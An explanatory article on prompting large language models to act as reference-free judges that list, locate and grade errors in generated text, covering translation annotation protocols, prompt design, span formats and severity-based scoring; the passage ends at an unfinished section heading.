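# Using a Large Language Model to Report, Locate and Grade Errors in Generated Text Without a Reference

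## What is an error report, and where did the idea come from?

An error report is a list of the mistakes in a text. Each entry gives the kind of mistake, the exact words that contain it, why they are wrong and how serious the mistake is. Since 2023, researchers have asked large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write these reports on text produced by other programs. A model in this role is called a *judge*. It receives the text, a set of error definitions and usually the input behind the text, but no correct answer to compare the text with.

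The use of language models to judge generated text has grown quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found language-model judges in 46% of those from 2025, compared with less than 1% before 2023. Error reports are less common than single scores. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that most automatic evaluators still give one number for a whole text.

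### The task

Suppose a weather service holds this data:

> Tue: rain, high 14 °C. Wed: dry, high 17 °C.

A program turns it into a forecast:

> Tuesday will be dry with a high of 14 °C. Wednesday will be warmer, and thunderstorms is likely.

A careful reader with the data at hand finds three errors.

| Span | Type | Severity | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dry" | contradiction | major | The data give rain for Tuesday. |
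| "thunderstorms" | contradiction | major | The data give a dry Wednesday. |
| "is" | grammar | minor | The plural subject needs "are". |

The word "warmer" appears nowhere in the data, but it follows from them, since 17 is more than 14. It stays off the list.

In general, a judge takes a source *x*, a generated text *y* and a set of error definitions *D*. It returns a report *R* = {*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}, where each error *e* consists of a type from *D*, a span of *y*, an explanation and a severity. The report should be empty if *y* has no errors. Some judges also give the whole text a score *z*.

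Published versions of the task differ in which parts of the report they request. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask for all four parts and a score in *DEE*. Kasner and colleagues ask for a span, a category and an optional reason. In *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025), the judge assesses one quality at a time, such as fluency or faithfulness to the source, and counts any problem with that quality as an error. For example, a needless opening phrase is an error when the quality is conciseness.

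Omissions fit the format badly because a span has to lie inside *y*, and a missing fact has no words there to mark. Human translation annotators can instead use a special omission tag, which *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) provides alongside ordinary highlighting.

An error report also depends on what statements are checked against. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked people to mark whatever was false in the real world, so a fact that a program invented was not an error if it happened to be true. Under that rule, "thunderstorms" would not be an error if there was a storm on the actual Wednesday. The weather example instead checks statements against the source, which is usually all that a judge without web access has.

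### Comparing a report with human annotation

Researchers test a judge against *gold annotation*, the human list that they treat as correct. Say a judge reports "dry" and "warmer" in the forecast. One of its two reports is real, so its *precision* is 1/2. It found one of the three real errors, so its *recall* is 1/3. The *F1* score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

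The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, which blocks an obvious trick. A judge that marked each of the forecast's 18 words as an error would have perfect recall, but a precision of 3/18 and an F1 of only 0.29. (Real spans often overlap only in part, and researchers have several ways of deciding what counts as a match.)

These figures can show that an evaluator is weaker than it seems. Thomson and Reiter checked an older automatic metric that extracts facts from a generated basketball report and looks them up in the game data. Text generators had scored above 90% on this metric, but it caught only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names that human annotators had marked. It could not report any other kind of error.

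Scores need a different comparison, such as *correlation*, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means they do so perfectly, 0 means they don't do so at all, and −1 means one rises as the other falls. Pearson's version measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks. Kendall's tau, in its simplest form, takes the number of pairs that the judge and human put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If a human ranks three texts A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, two pairs match and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of matching pairs, here 2/3. Translation researchers mostly apply it to whole systems, averaging each system's scores over many *segments* (sentences or paragraphs).

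Annotators also disagree with one another, and some of their agreement is due to chance. The *kappa* statistic corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. If two annotators agree on 90% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. But kappa assumes a fixed set of items to label, which doesn't exist when annotators choose their own spans. Kasner and colleagues therefore compare annotators with F1 and with measures designed for spans.

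### References, scores and training

People often conflate three design choices: whether the evaluator needs a reference, whether it returns a score or an error report, and whether its developers prompted a general model or trained a specialized one. These choices are independent, and most combinations exist.

A *reference* is a text that people have written or approved as correct. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) distinguishes it from the *context*, which is everything else an evaluator may see. A reference-free evaluator still reads the original sentence when checking a translation, or the article when checking a summary.

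The case for evaluating text without references starts with a flaw in older metrics, which can score a false sentence above a true one because it shares more words with the reference. BLEU, the most common of these metrics, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, averages over several sequence lengths and lowers the score of texts that are too short. Suppose the reference is "Tuesday will be rainy with a high of 14 °C". The false sentence "Tuesday will be dry with a high of 14 °C" shares nine of its ten words and seven of its nine word pairs with the reference, while the true sentence "Expect showers on Tuesday and a maximum of 14 °C" shares only five words and two pairs.

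Better references help somewhat. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, noted that human translators tend to keep the word order of the original, so BLEU favours systems that do the same. They had linguists reword the references as heavily as they could. With the reworded references, BLEU ranked 22 English–German systems in an order closer to the human ranking, and Kendall's tau rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Giving BLEU several references did no better than using the reworded set alone. References also cost money, and a task like conversation has no single right reply.

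References are still useful. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) finds that reference-free translation metrics are not far behind those that use references, but that good references improve accuracy in most cases.

Evaluating text without a reference does not necessarily produce an error report. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, had ChatGPT grade summaries, dialogues, stories and paraphrases without references, but asked it only for a number or a choice between two texts. Such scores can be useful for ranking even when they give little information about a single text. When Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT-4 for a score from 0 to 100 without a reference, about 60% of all segments got a 95. The average scores still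 put 87.6% of system pairs in the same order as human judges did, compared with 70.8% for BLEU, but an editor given a 95 would not know which word to check.

A *prompted* judge is a general model that follows written instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples. A *trained* judge is a model whose makers have adjusted it on many annotated texts. Whether a judge is trained doesn't determine whether it writes error reports or needs a reference. InstructScore, for instance, is a trained judge that does both.

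### The human practice behind the format

People, mainly translators, developed the error report format. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, grew out of two European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it into the version that most later work follows. They argued that anyone who scores a translation has already noticed its faults and may as well write them down. Professional translators read each segment in the context of its document, highlighted up to five errors per segment, and gave each error a category and a severity. The team then used fixed weights to convert these marks into a score. Some MQM schemes have a "critical" severity above "major", but the team dropped it because they expected annotators to distinguish between the two too subjectively.

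The change of method altered the rankings. At WMT 2020, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, the official English–German ratings had placed one of three human translations last among the ten translations that the team re-examined. Under MQM, it came third, behind the other two human translations.

MQM is slow and needs specialists. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as a plain 0–100 rating. Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), drops the error categories. Annotators mark each error span as major (such as a changed meaning) or minor (a slip in grammar or style), then score the segment from 0 to 100 while they can see their marks. In a test on English–German systems, ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's MQM annotation. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a variant for several translations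 at once, defines the scale by how much work the translation still needs. A score of 85 or more means little or no proofreading, and 20 or less means translating again from scratch.

RATE, by contrast, requires more detailed annotation. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that two severity grades are too coarse for modern systems and that MQM overloads annotators with categories, including 36 subcategories in its core version alone. RATE has five severity levels, separate scores for accuracy and fluency, and ten main categories split into errors of meaning and errors of form.

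The closest precedent outside translation is the basketball study by Thomson and Reiter. Three crowdworkers checked 21 computer-written match reports, after each had passed a test by finding at least 70% of the known errors in a sample. They sorted errors into six types, such as wrong number, wrong name and misleading context, and supplied corrections. A majority vote decided the final list of 418 errors, about 20 per match report, and the crowdworkers' agreement on error type had a kappa of 0.79. Annotating each match report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

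| Protocol | Marks on the text | Severity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, in the version of Freitag and colleagues | span, category | major, minor, neutral | computed from the marks |
| ESA | span | major, minor | 0–100, from the annotator |
| RATE | span, category | 1 to 5 | accuracy and fluency, 1–100 each |
| Thomson and Reiter | span, type, correction | none | none |

Even gold annotation depends partly on convention, because some mistakes can be counted in more than one way. If a basketball report credits one player with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to another, the mistake can be counted as two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter's rule is to choose the reading with fewer errors.

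The choice of annotators matters even more. For English–Russian translations, the official WMT annotators, using ESA, marked 0.65 errors per segment and spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment. Popov and colleagues gave their own evaluators nearly the same ESA task, and they marked 3.34 errors per segment. Their professional translators, using RATE, marked 4.66 and spent over six minutes per segment. A judge that found every error the professional translators marked would seem to report far too many if it were scored against the WMT annotations.

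### From scores to reports, 2023–2026

Within a few months, researchers were using language models to produce reports in this format. In February 2023 Kocmi and Federmann published GEMBA, a set of prompts that ask a GPT model for a score, and found that only GPT-3.5 and larger models could do this. In March *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) had a model imitate an MQM annotator and mark major and minor errors. AutoMQM took a similar approach that year with Google's PaLM-2, but drew its worked examples from existing MQM data, which limited it to two language pairs. In October Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, removed that limit by using three fixed examples that work for any pair, and their GPT-4 judge ordered 96.5% of system pairs correctly in that year's WMT test. Two trained judges, InstructScore and TIGERScore,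 also date from 2023. According to Kartáč and colleagues, both were trained on data made with GPT-4, and only TIGERScore works without a reference. In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues extended the idea beyond translation with AntEval, a set of 15,000 social media posts, dialogues, paraphrases and stories from the payment platform Alipay. They gave GPT-4 their error definitions, had it report the errors in each text with severities from −5 to −1, and trained a smaller judge on the results. OpeNLGauge, which Kartáč and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no commercial model, since five freely downloadable models report errors and a sixth merges their lists. The latest system is ORBIT, from October 2026. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, based its prompts on the RATE protocol and tested them against several professional linguists per text. The best version matched those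 experts at finding error spans for about a twentieth of the cost, but the test covered only translations, mostly from English into Russian.

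## How is a model prompted to produce an error report?

A judge's prompt consists of fixed instructions plus a particular text and its source. The complete prompt below, for the weather forecast, borrows elements from several published ones. The judge has to answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read.

```
TASK
You are an editor who checks computer-written weather forecasts.
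Compare the forecast with the data and list every error in it.

A prompt for checking a forecast against its data can define three error types. An error is a "contradiction" if the data rule out what the forecast states, "unsupported" if the data neither state nor imply it, and "grammar" if the wording breaks a rule of English grammar or spelling.

SEVERITY
major: the error would mislead a reader about the weather.
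minor: a reader would notice the error but still get the weather right.

RULES
Use only the data below, not outside knowledge.
Report only the error types above. Ignore style and missing facts.
If there are no errors, return an empty list and a score of 5.
Give a score below 5 only if you list at least one error.

DATA
Tue: rain, high 14 °C. Wed: dry, high 17 °C.

FORECAST
Tuesday will be dry with a high of 14 °C. Wednesday will be warmer,
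and thunderstorms is likely.

OUTPUT
Return only a JSON object with the fields "errors" and "score".
"errors" is a list. Each item has four fields, in this order:
  "reason": why the passage is wrong
  "text": the shortest passage with the error, copied exactly
  "type": one of the error types above
  "severity": "major" or "minor"
"score" is a whole number from 1 (useless) to 5 (no errors).
```

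### What each part is for

The prompt opens by giving the judge model a role and a task, so that it doesn't do something related instead, such as rewriting the forecast. Kartáč and colleagues also describe the text generator's task, such as writing one paragraph about a venue from a list of its features, to give the judge an idea of what the text should look like.

Definitions of the error types settle borderline cases in advance. Without the "unsupported" type, the model would have to guess whether a wind speed that isn't in the data counts as an error. However, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-as-Experts* that a judge with more MQM subcategories in its prompt catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

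Each severity grade needs an *anchor*, a short description that ties it to an effect on the reader. Without one, the model may interpret "major" differently each time. Kartáč and colleagues first used words to grade both the severity of each error and the quality of the whole text, but models sometimes mixed up the two scales. They then switched severity to numbers from 1 to 5 and kept words, from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent", for the whole text. The weather prompt does the reverse, with words for severity and numbers for the whole text.

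The data and the forecast have separate headings because a model could otherwise confuse them. For example, the word "dry" appears in both, but only its use in the forecast can be an error.

Most of the rules guard against false alarms. A judge that draws on outside knowledge may mark a statement as an error even though the data support it. A judge asked to assess one aspect tends to drift to others, so Kartáč and colleagues instruct it to assess only the named aspect and give it a list of aspects to ignore. Asking for errors also implies that there are some, so the prompt has to make an empty report acceptable. The last rule requires the judge to name an error or give full marks, because it can otherwise give a text a mediocre score without finding anything wrong with it.

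Some prompts limit what the model reports. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, found that OpenAI's o3 model reported too many errors and marked more words than necessary, so they told it to leave out doubtful cases and mark only the smallest faulty stretch. Kartáč and colleagues noticed that long stories produced long lists of errors, and limited each report to the eight most severe. This keeps reports readable, but a story with twenty errors gets as many entries as a story with eight.

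Models don't always follow the scoring rules in a prompt. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) told four models to give a score of 0 to any translation in the wrong language variant. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, but the models consistently gave these high scores.

### GEMBA-MQM: one prompt for all language pairs

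Kocmi and Federmann modelled the GEMBA-MQM prompt on the guidelines for human annotators. A short opening message gives GPT-4 the role of an annotator of machine translation quality. The main message starts with the source segment and its translation, each labelled with its language and enclosed in triple backticks. After them comes the instruction to identify the error types in the translation and classify them. The prompt names the categories without defining them:

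| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | grammar, spelling, punctuation, register (level of formality), inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | inconsistent use, inappropriate for context |
| Style | awkward |
| Others | non-translation, other, no-error |

The prompt defines the three severities. Critical errors prevent the reader from understanding the text. Major errors disrupt the flow, but the reader can still understand the text. Minor errors don't disrupt the flow or prevent understanding.

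These anchors describe how readable a text is, which can conflict with how accurate it is. If GPT-4 applied them literally, it would label "dry" in the weather forecast a minor error, because the sentence is easy to read. The prompt that Almaghout and colleagues used for MQM avoids this problem by defining major errors as those that may mislead the reader by significantly changing the meaning.

The prompt gives GPT-4 three demonstrations, each containing a source, a translation and a list of errors under the headings "Critical", "Major" and "Minor". Each entry gives the error's category, its subcategory and the affected words. A heading with no errors is marked "no-error". The lists contain no explanations or score.

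- In an English–German customer service message, the translation ends with the stray English word "involvement", a major mistranslation. It also leaves out "the account holder", a major omission, and has minor errors of grammar and register.
- An English–Czech news sentence has the phrase for "in Vienna" twice, a major addition. It also omits "the stop-start", another major error, and uses an unsuitable word for "sides", a minor one.
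- A Chinese–English business listing contains two critical errors, the meaningless additions and mistranslations "of high-speed rail" and "go to the reviews". It also has an awkward "etc.,", which is minor.

The demonstrations are the same for every language pair, so a user replaces only the language names and the two segments. Kocmi and Federmann accepted that examples in the right language would probably work better.

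The original list had one more category, *locale convention*, for the local format of things like dates and currencies. GPT-3.5 Turbo misused this category, which accounted for 32% of the errors it reported in a test on fifteen languages paired with English. For example, it marked "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price, perhaps because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro. Kocmi and Federmann deleted the category instead of explaining it better. The model then assigned about half of these errors to other categories and stopped reporting the rest. The change improved system rankings for Czech and German but made them slightly worse across all fifteen languages, so it is unclear whether deletion was the best remedy.

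### AntEval: broad categories first, then details

MQM categories such as "untranslated text" are of little use for social media posts or stories. For the AntEval data, Zhang and colleagues wrote definitions of three principal categories that suit many kinds of text:

- **Reliability:** the text is inaccurate, invented or inappropriate, or misunderstands what the user wanted.
- **Bias and toxicity:** the text contains stereotypes, or is offensive or hateful towards a group of users.
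- **Basic errors:** the text lacks fluency, coherence or consistency, or makes no sense because of repetition or misused language.

A template combines these definitions with the user's input and the generated text. GPT-4 first decides which of the three categories are present. It then reports each error with a more specific type, a location, an explanation and a severity from −5 to −1. The text's score is the sum of the severities.

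For the weather forecast, GPT-4 might first answer that there are reliability errors and basic errors. It might then report "dry" and "thunderstorms" as reliability errors with a severity of −4 each, and "is" as a basic error with a severity of −1, for a total score of −9.

AntEval's method produces more information than GEMBA-MQM's because it includes an explanation of every error. It also covers faults unrelated to the source, such as insults. The decision about broad categories is only a few words long, so that step can also be used alone as a quick check, as it is in DEE, the judge that Zhang and colleagues trained on these reports.

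### Giving the location of an error

The most exact way to locate an error is to give its character positions. In the forecast, "thunderstorms" occupies characters 72 to 84, counting from 0. But language models are bad at finding such numbers because they process text as *tokens*, chunks that often contain several letters, and have no direct access to the position of each character.

Almaghout and colleagues asked their four models to quote each error and give its start and end positions. For every model, on both MQM and ESA data, at least 80% of the spans at those positions did not match the quoted words. The team therefore ignored the positions, searched for the quoted words and took the first match.

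Numbering the words can help a lot, depending on the task. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) inserted the character position before each word. This raised F1 by between 0.24 and 0.52 when four models marked names of people and places. But on translation errors, F1 was still only 0.08 to 0.10, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 when the same models put tags around the errors. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers make the text harder for a model to interpret.

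#### Quoting the words

A quotation is short, and a program can find it with an ordinary text search. The main risk is that the model doesn't copy exactly. Semin and colleagues note that models tend to correct typos, capital letters and even false statements as they copy. This is a particular problem in an error report, where the most important passages are the ones with something to correct. If a judge miscopies part of the forecast as "thunderstorms are", the search finds nothing. A program can accept near matches, but it may then mark the wrong passage.

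*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) measured how often models misquote a text when asked to quote each span with a little of its context. Across six datasets, which ranged from translation errors to legal questions, an average of 8.5% of the quotations were not in the text. For the legal passages, which were long, the figure was 22.4%.

Repeated words cause a different problem. Suppose the forecast were "Tuesday will be wet and Wednesday will be wet". Only the second "wet" is wrong, but a program that takes the first match would mark the first, which is correct. The Czech demonstration in GEMBA-MQM has the same problem, because the phrase for "in Vienna" occurs twice in the sentence and the two differ only by a capital letter.

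When a quotation matches more than one place in the text, the prompt can request a longer quotation, such as "Wednesday will be wet", or an *occurrence index*, a number that shows which match the model means. Semin and colleagues tested the index on an artificial task with many repeated words, where it raised F1 by roughly 0.3 to 0.5. It made no clear difference on translation errors, most of which have unique wording. An index also requires the model to count, though only words.

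Very short spans are even harder to locate by text search. Štulc and Drchal found that 22% of the error spans in their translation data begin or end inside a word, typically because a grammatical ending is wrong. If the span were just an "s", a search of the weather forecast would find five matches.

#### Tagging the text

In *Tagged Span Annotation*, the format that Yeom and colleagues entered in WMT 2025, the model writes out the whole text again and puts numbered tags around the errors:

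```
Tuesday will be <v0>dry</v0> with a high of 14 °C. Wednesday will be
warmer, and <v1>thunderstorms</v1> <v2>is</v2> likely.
```

A list after the text then gives the severity and category of each numbered error. Repeated words are no longer a problem, because each tag is placed at the error it marks.

Yeom and colleagues compared three formats on about 40,000 translated segments in six language pairs, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. GPT-4.1 answers directly, while o3 and o4-mini are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives F1 for the characters marked as errors.

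| Format | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Character positions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Tags | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Tags were best for both reasoning models but did not help GPT-4.1. Surprisingly, the reasoning models did better with positions than with quotations. Semin and colleagues suggest this may be because a reasoning model can number the characters one by one before it answers. Almaghout and colleagues had switched reasoning off or set it to low in three of their four models, which may be why the positions they got were so poor.

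The drawback of tags is that the model has to copy the whole text. Štulc and Drchal found that 34.6% of tagged texts differed from the original, which made all the tags in those texts unusable under the strict rules of the test. To prevent this, their program blocks, each time the model chooses a token, every token that would neither continue the original text nor form part of a valid tag. With this constraint, only 0.022% of 255,312 attempts failed to reproduce the text, mostly because the model ran out of space or never finished reasoning.

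Exact copying does not make the judge better at recognising errors. With the control, the strongest model's F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.51 on essays by language learners, but stayed at 0.14 on translation errors. Across the models that Štulc and Drchal compared, controlled tagging was about as accurate as quotation on translation errors and legal questions, and less accurate on the other four datasets. The method also needs access to the model's choice of tokens, which the public interfaces of commercial models often don't provide.

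Whether a quotation or a tagged copy is shorter depends on the length of the text and the number of errors. Quoting the only error in a long passage takes far fewer words than copying the whole passage with tags, but a tagged copy can be shorter when a learner's essay has fourteen errors.

#### Omissions

When a text omits a fact, as the forecast omits Wednesday's high of 17 °C, the judge has no words to quote or tag. The weather prompt includes an instruction to ignore omissions, but summaries and translations often need to be checked for them.

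GEMBA-MQM's demonstrations report an omission by quoting the missing words from the source, such as "the account holder". The MQM prompt of Almaghout and colleagues also allows spans in the source, with a field for which text each span belongs to. Their ESA prompt has the model write "missing" instead of a position. In Tagged Span Annotation, the model inserts an empty pair of tags where the words should have been, as in `warmer<v3></v3>`. This is the most precise option, but the missing words may fit in several places. The WMT scoring program that Yeom and colleagues used ignores omissions, so their F1 figures don't measure how well the model placed these tags.

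### JSON, and room to reason

A program can extract the errors from a plain-text report if each line has a label such as "Location" or "Severity". JSON is more dependable because its syntax is strict, and *constrained decoding* can enforce that syntax by blocking any token that would break it. Constrained decoding can also restrict the severity field to "major" or "minor".

Ordinary constrained decoding controls the form of an answer but not its content, so a judge can return valid JSON with a quotation that is not in the text. When Štulc and Drchal enforced JSON, unusable answers fell from 0.54% to 0.01%, but the program still could not find 9.2% of the quotations. Semin and colleagues solved this problem with LogitMatch, which also limits the quotation field to passages from the text.

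Strict formats may also make a model reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. On reasoning tasks such as school mathematics, answers were usually worse in enforced JSON than in free text, partly because of the order of the fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reason, so it never worked the problem out first. But on classification tasks, answers in JSON were often as good as those in free text or better, perhaps because the format limited the possible answers.

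An error report involves both reasoning and classification, and researchers have drawn different conclusions about which output format to use. Kartáč and colleagues chose plain text with labelled lines because of findings like these. Kasner and colleagues enforced JSON but put a field for the reason first. The model can also answer freely and then convert its answer to JSON, which Tam and colleagues found causes almost no loss of accuracy.

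The conflict matters less with current reasoning models, since they can reason freely before the constraints apply to the final answer. In tests by Štulc and Drchal, enforcing JSON changed F1 by less than 0.02 even with reasoning switched off. Semin and colleagues got mixed results. Without enforced JSON, their models sometimes wrote a few sentences of reasoning without being asked to, which could improve the answer.

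The order of the fields can matter because a model writes from left to right, and each token depends on those before it. An explanation can influence the severity rating if it comes first, but once the model has written "major", it can only justify that choice. Kartáč and colleagues request the overall score after the list of errors for the same reason. The benefit for error reports is supported more by this reasoning than by evidence, since Kasner and colleagues found that dropping the explanations altogether made little difference to accuracy.

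### From the answer to usable records

A judge might respond to the weather prompt with this:

```
{"errors": [
  {"reason": "The data give rain for Tuesday.",
   "text": "dry", "type": "contradiction", "severity": "major"},
  {"reason": "The data give a dry Wednesday.",
   "text": "thunderstorms", "type": "contradiction", "severity": "major"},
  {"reason": "The plural subject needs \"are\".",
   "text": "is", "type": "grammar", "severity": "minor"}],
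 "score": 2}
```

A program reads the JSON, checks that each type and severity is on the list of allowed values, and searches the forecast for each quotation. All three quotations occur exactly once, so it can store three complete records:

| Characters | Span | Type | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 | dry | contradiction | major | The data give rain for Tuesday. |
| 72–84 | thunderstorms | contradiction | major | The data give a dry Wednesday. |
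| 86–87 | is | grammar | minor | The plural subject needs "are". |

The backslashes in this answer's third reason show that the quotation marks around "are" belong to the sentence. Without the backslashes, the field would end too early and the program could not read the JSON.

Extra text is another common cause of failure. Yeom and colleagues found that a GEMBA judge often added explanations around its JSON. When they told it not to, its average F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.17, although its ability to find errors had presumably not changed. Some reasoning models don't support enforced JSON. For these, Kasner and colleagues delete the reasoning and keep the last valid JSON object in the answer. Tam and colleagues improved results by having a model repair the format of unreadable answers in a second step.

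Some answers remain unreadable even with constrained decoding. Semin and colleagues mention models that get stuck in a loop until they reach the length limit. Almaghout and colleagues left out every segment for which at least one of their four models gave no readable answer, which removed between 1.1% and 7.3% of each dataset. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it could make them all look better than they are if difficult texts cause more failures.

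When repair fails, the program should record that the judge gave no usable answer. If it stores an empty list instead, the unchecked text will look error-free.

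## How do severities become a score, and can a model grade severity?

Most scoring rules turn each severity grade into penalty points and add the points up. In the version of MQM that Freitag and colleagues introduced, the penalty for a segment is

5 × major + 1 × minor + 0.1 × minor punctuation + 25 × non-translation

The last term applies to a segment so garbled that an annotator can't pick out individual errors. Minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, add little to the penalty because a program can easily fix them. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma" for "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and adds the full 5 points. Because annotators mark at most five errors per segment, the penalty runs from 0 to 25. Some researchers negate it so that a higher score is better.

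The weather forecast has two major errors ("dry" and "thunderstorms") and one minor error ("is"), so its penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

### Other scoring rules

AntEval's severities are already numbers, so it adds them to get the score (−9 for the forecast) without first converting words to points. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a similar judge with a four-point scale, where errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 give a score of −6. A score of 0 means that the judge found no errors, but it may have missed some.

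RATE also adds up severities, which it grades from 1 to 5. Grades 4 and 5 are for errors that mislead the reader or badly distort the meaning. Grades 2 and 3 are for awkward or ungrammatical wording that leaves the essential information intact. Grade 1 is for debatable points that some translators wouldn't count as mistakes. To compare RATE with MQM, Popov and colleagues treat grades 4 and 5 as major and grades 2 and 3 as minor, and drop grade 1.

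Converting RATE severities to MQM points can reverse the ranking of two texts. A text with three errors of severity 3 has a penalty of 9 under RATE but only 3 under MQM. A text with one error of severity 5 has a penalty of 5 under both, so it ranks as the better text only under RATE.

In ESA, the annotator marks the errors and then chooses a score from 0 to 100 without using a formula. A score of 0 means that no meaning is preserved, 33 that some is, 66 that most is, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect. The tutorial by Kocmi and colleagues includes several translations of a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside". Annotators learn to give about 80 if the translation has "walked" instead of "ran", 20 if it has "stayed inside" instead of "ran outside", and 5 if it omits the dog. MQM would deduct 5 points for each of the last two errors.

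| Rule | "dry" | "thunderstorms" | "is" | Score for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| AntEval | −4 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| RATE | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| RATE converted to MQM | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| ESA | major | major | minor | the annotator's choice, perhaps 25 |

The scoring rule can affect which system wins even when the annotations stay the same. Popov and colleagues scored one set of RATE annotations in three ways to compare seven machine translation systems with a human translator. The human came third on converted MQM points, second on the sum of severities (where the top three did not differ significantly), and first on the average of the accuracy and fluency ratings, by only 0.07 points out of 100. The human translation was the most fluent but the third most accurate. Errors of meaning averaged 3.9 in severity, compared with 2.7 for errors of form, so a rule that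 weights major errors heavily mostly measures accuracy.

### Where the weights come from

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of systems stable when they resampled the data and telling the systems apart. The MQM standard had recommended 10. They therefore tuned the weight for ranking translation systems and did not derive it from how much an error harms a reader.

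Kocmi and colleagues later found some independent support for it. Their ESA annotators had both marked errors and scored each segment, and the weight that made the marks fit the scores best was 4.8.

Other users weight errors differently. According to *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022), the translation company Translated counts a major error as only two minor ones. Weights for critical errors vary even more. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights by how stable the resulting rankings were. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.27. Raising only the critical weight, from 10 to 15, lowered the correlation to 0.05.

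### Do errors add up?

Adding penalties assumes that each error does a fixed amount of harm, whatever else is in the text. This is often false.

With a ratio of 5 to 1, a forecast with five spelling mistakes gets the same score as one that predicts a dry day when it will rain, which a newspaper editor might accept but a hiker wouldn't. One solution is to set the weights for each purpose. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), the penalty is a category weight multiplied by a severity score, and the evaluator judges severity by the error's likely real-world effect. However, scores from projects with different weights are then no longer comparable.

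#### Length

Longer texts receive more penalties. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a segment with two major errors, which receives a penalty of 10 points. If the source and its translation are both repeated, the penalty doubles to 20, although the quality is the same.

The usual remedy is to divide by length. *LQM* (2026) uses this formula:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words))

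The forecast has 18 words and a penalty of 11, so it scores 100 × (1 − 11/18) ≈ 39. If the program added 82 words of correct forecast for the rest of the week, the score would rise to 89, but readers would still be wrong about Tuesday and Wednesday. A text generator could exploit this by padding its output. Very short texts have the opposite problem, because one major error reduces the score of a five-word text to 0.

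Dividing by length also made the marks a worse guide to human scores in the ESA data. The number of major errors in a segment correlated with the annotator's score at −0.52, but the number relative to length correlated at only −0.37. The unit of length may matter less. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared judges that saw the comic's pictures with judges that saw only its text. Judges with pictures reported fewer penalty points per 100 words, and also fewer per segment and per source character.

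A cap is another way to limit the effect of length. Freitag and colleagues limited annotators to five errors per segment for this reason. *MQM-APE* (2024) instead sets a minimum score of −25, which also limits the effect of a judge that reports far too many errors. But a cap hides differences between bad texts. MQM-APE subtracts 25 points for a critical error, so a translation with one critical error gets the same score as one that also has ten major errors.

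#### One mistake, two penalties

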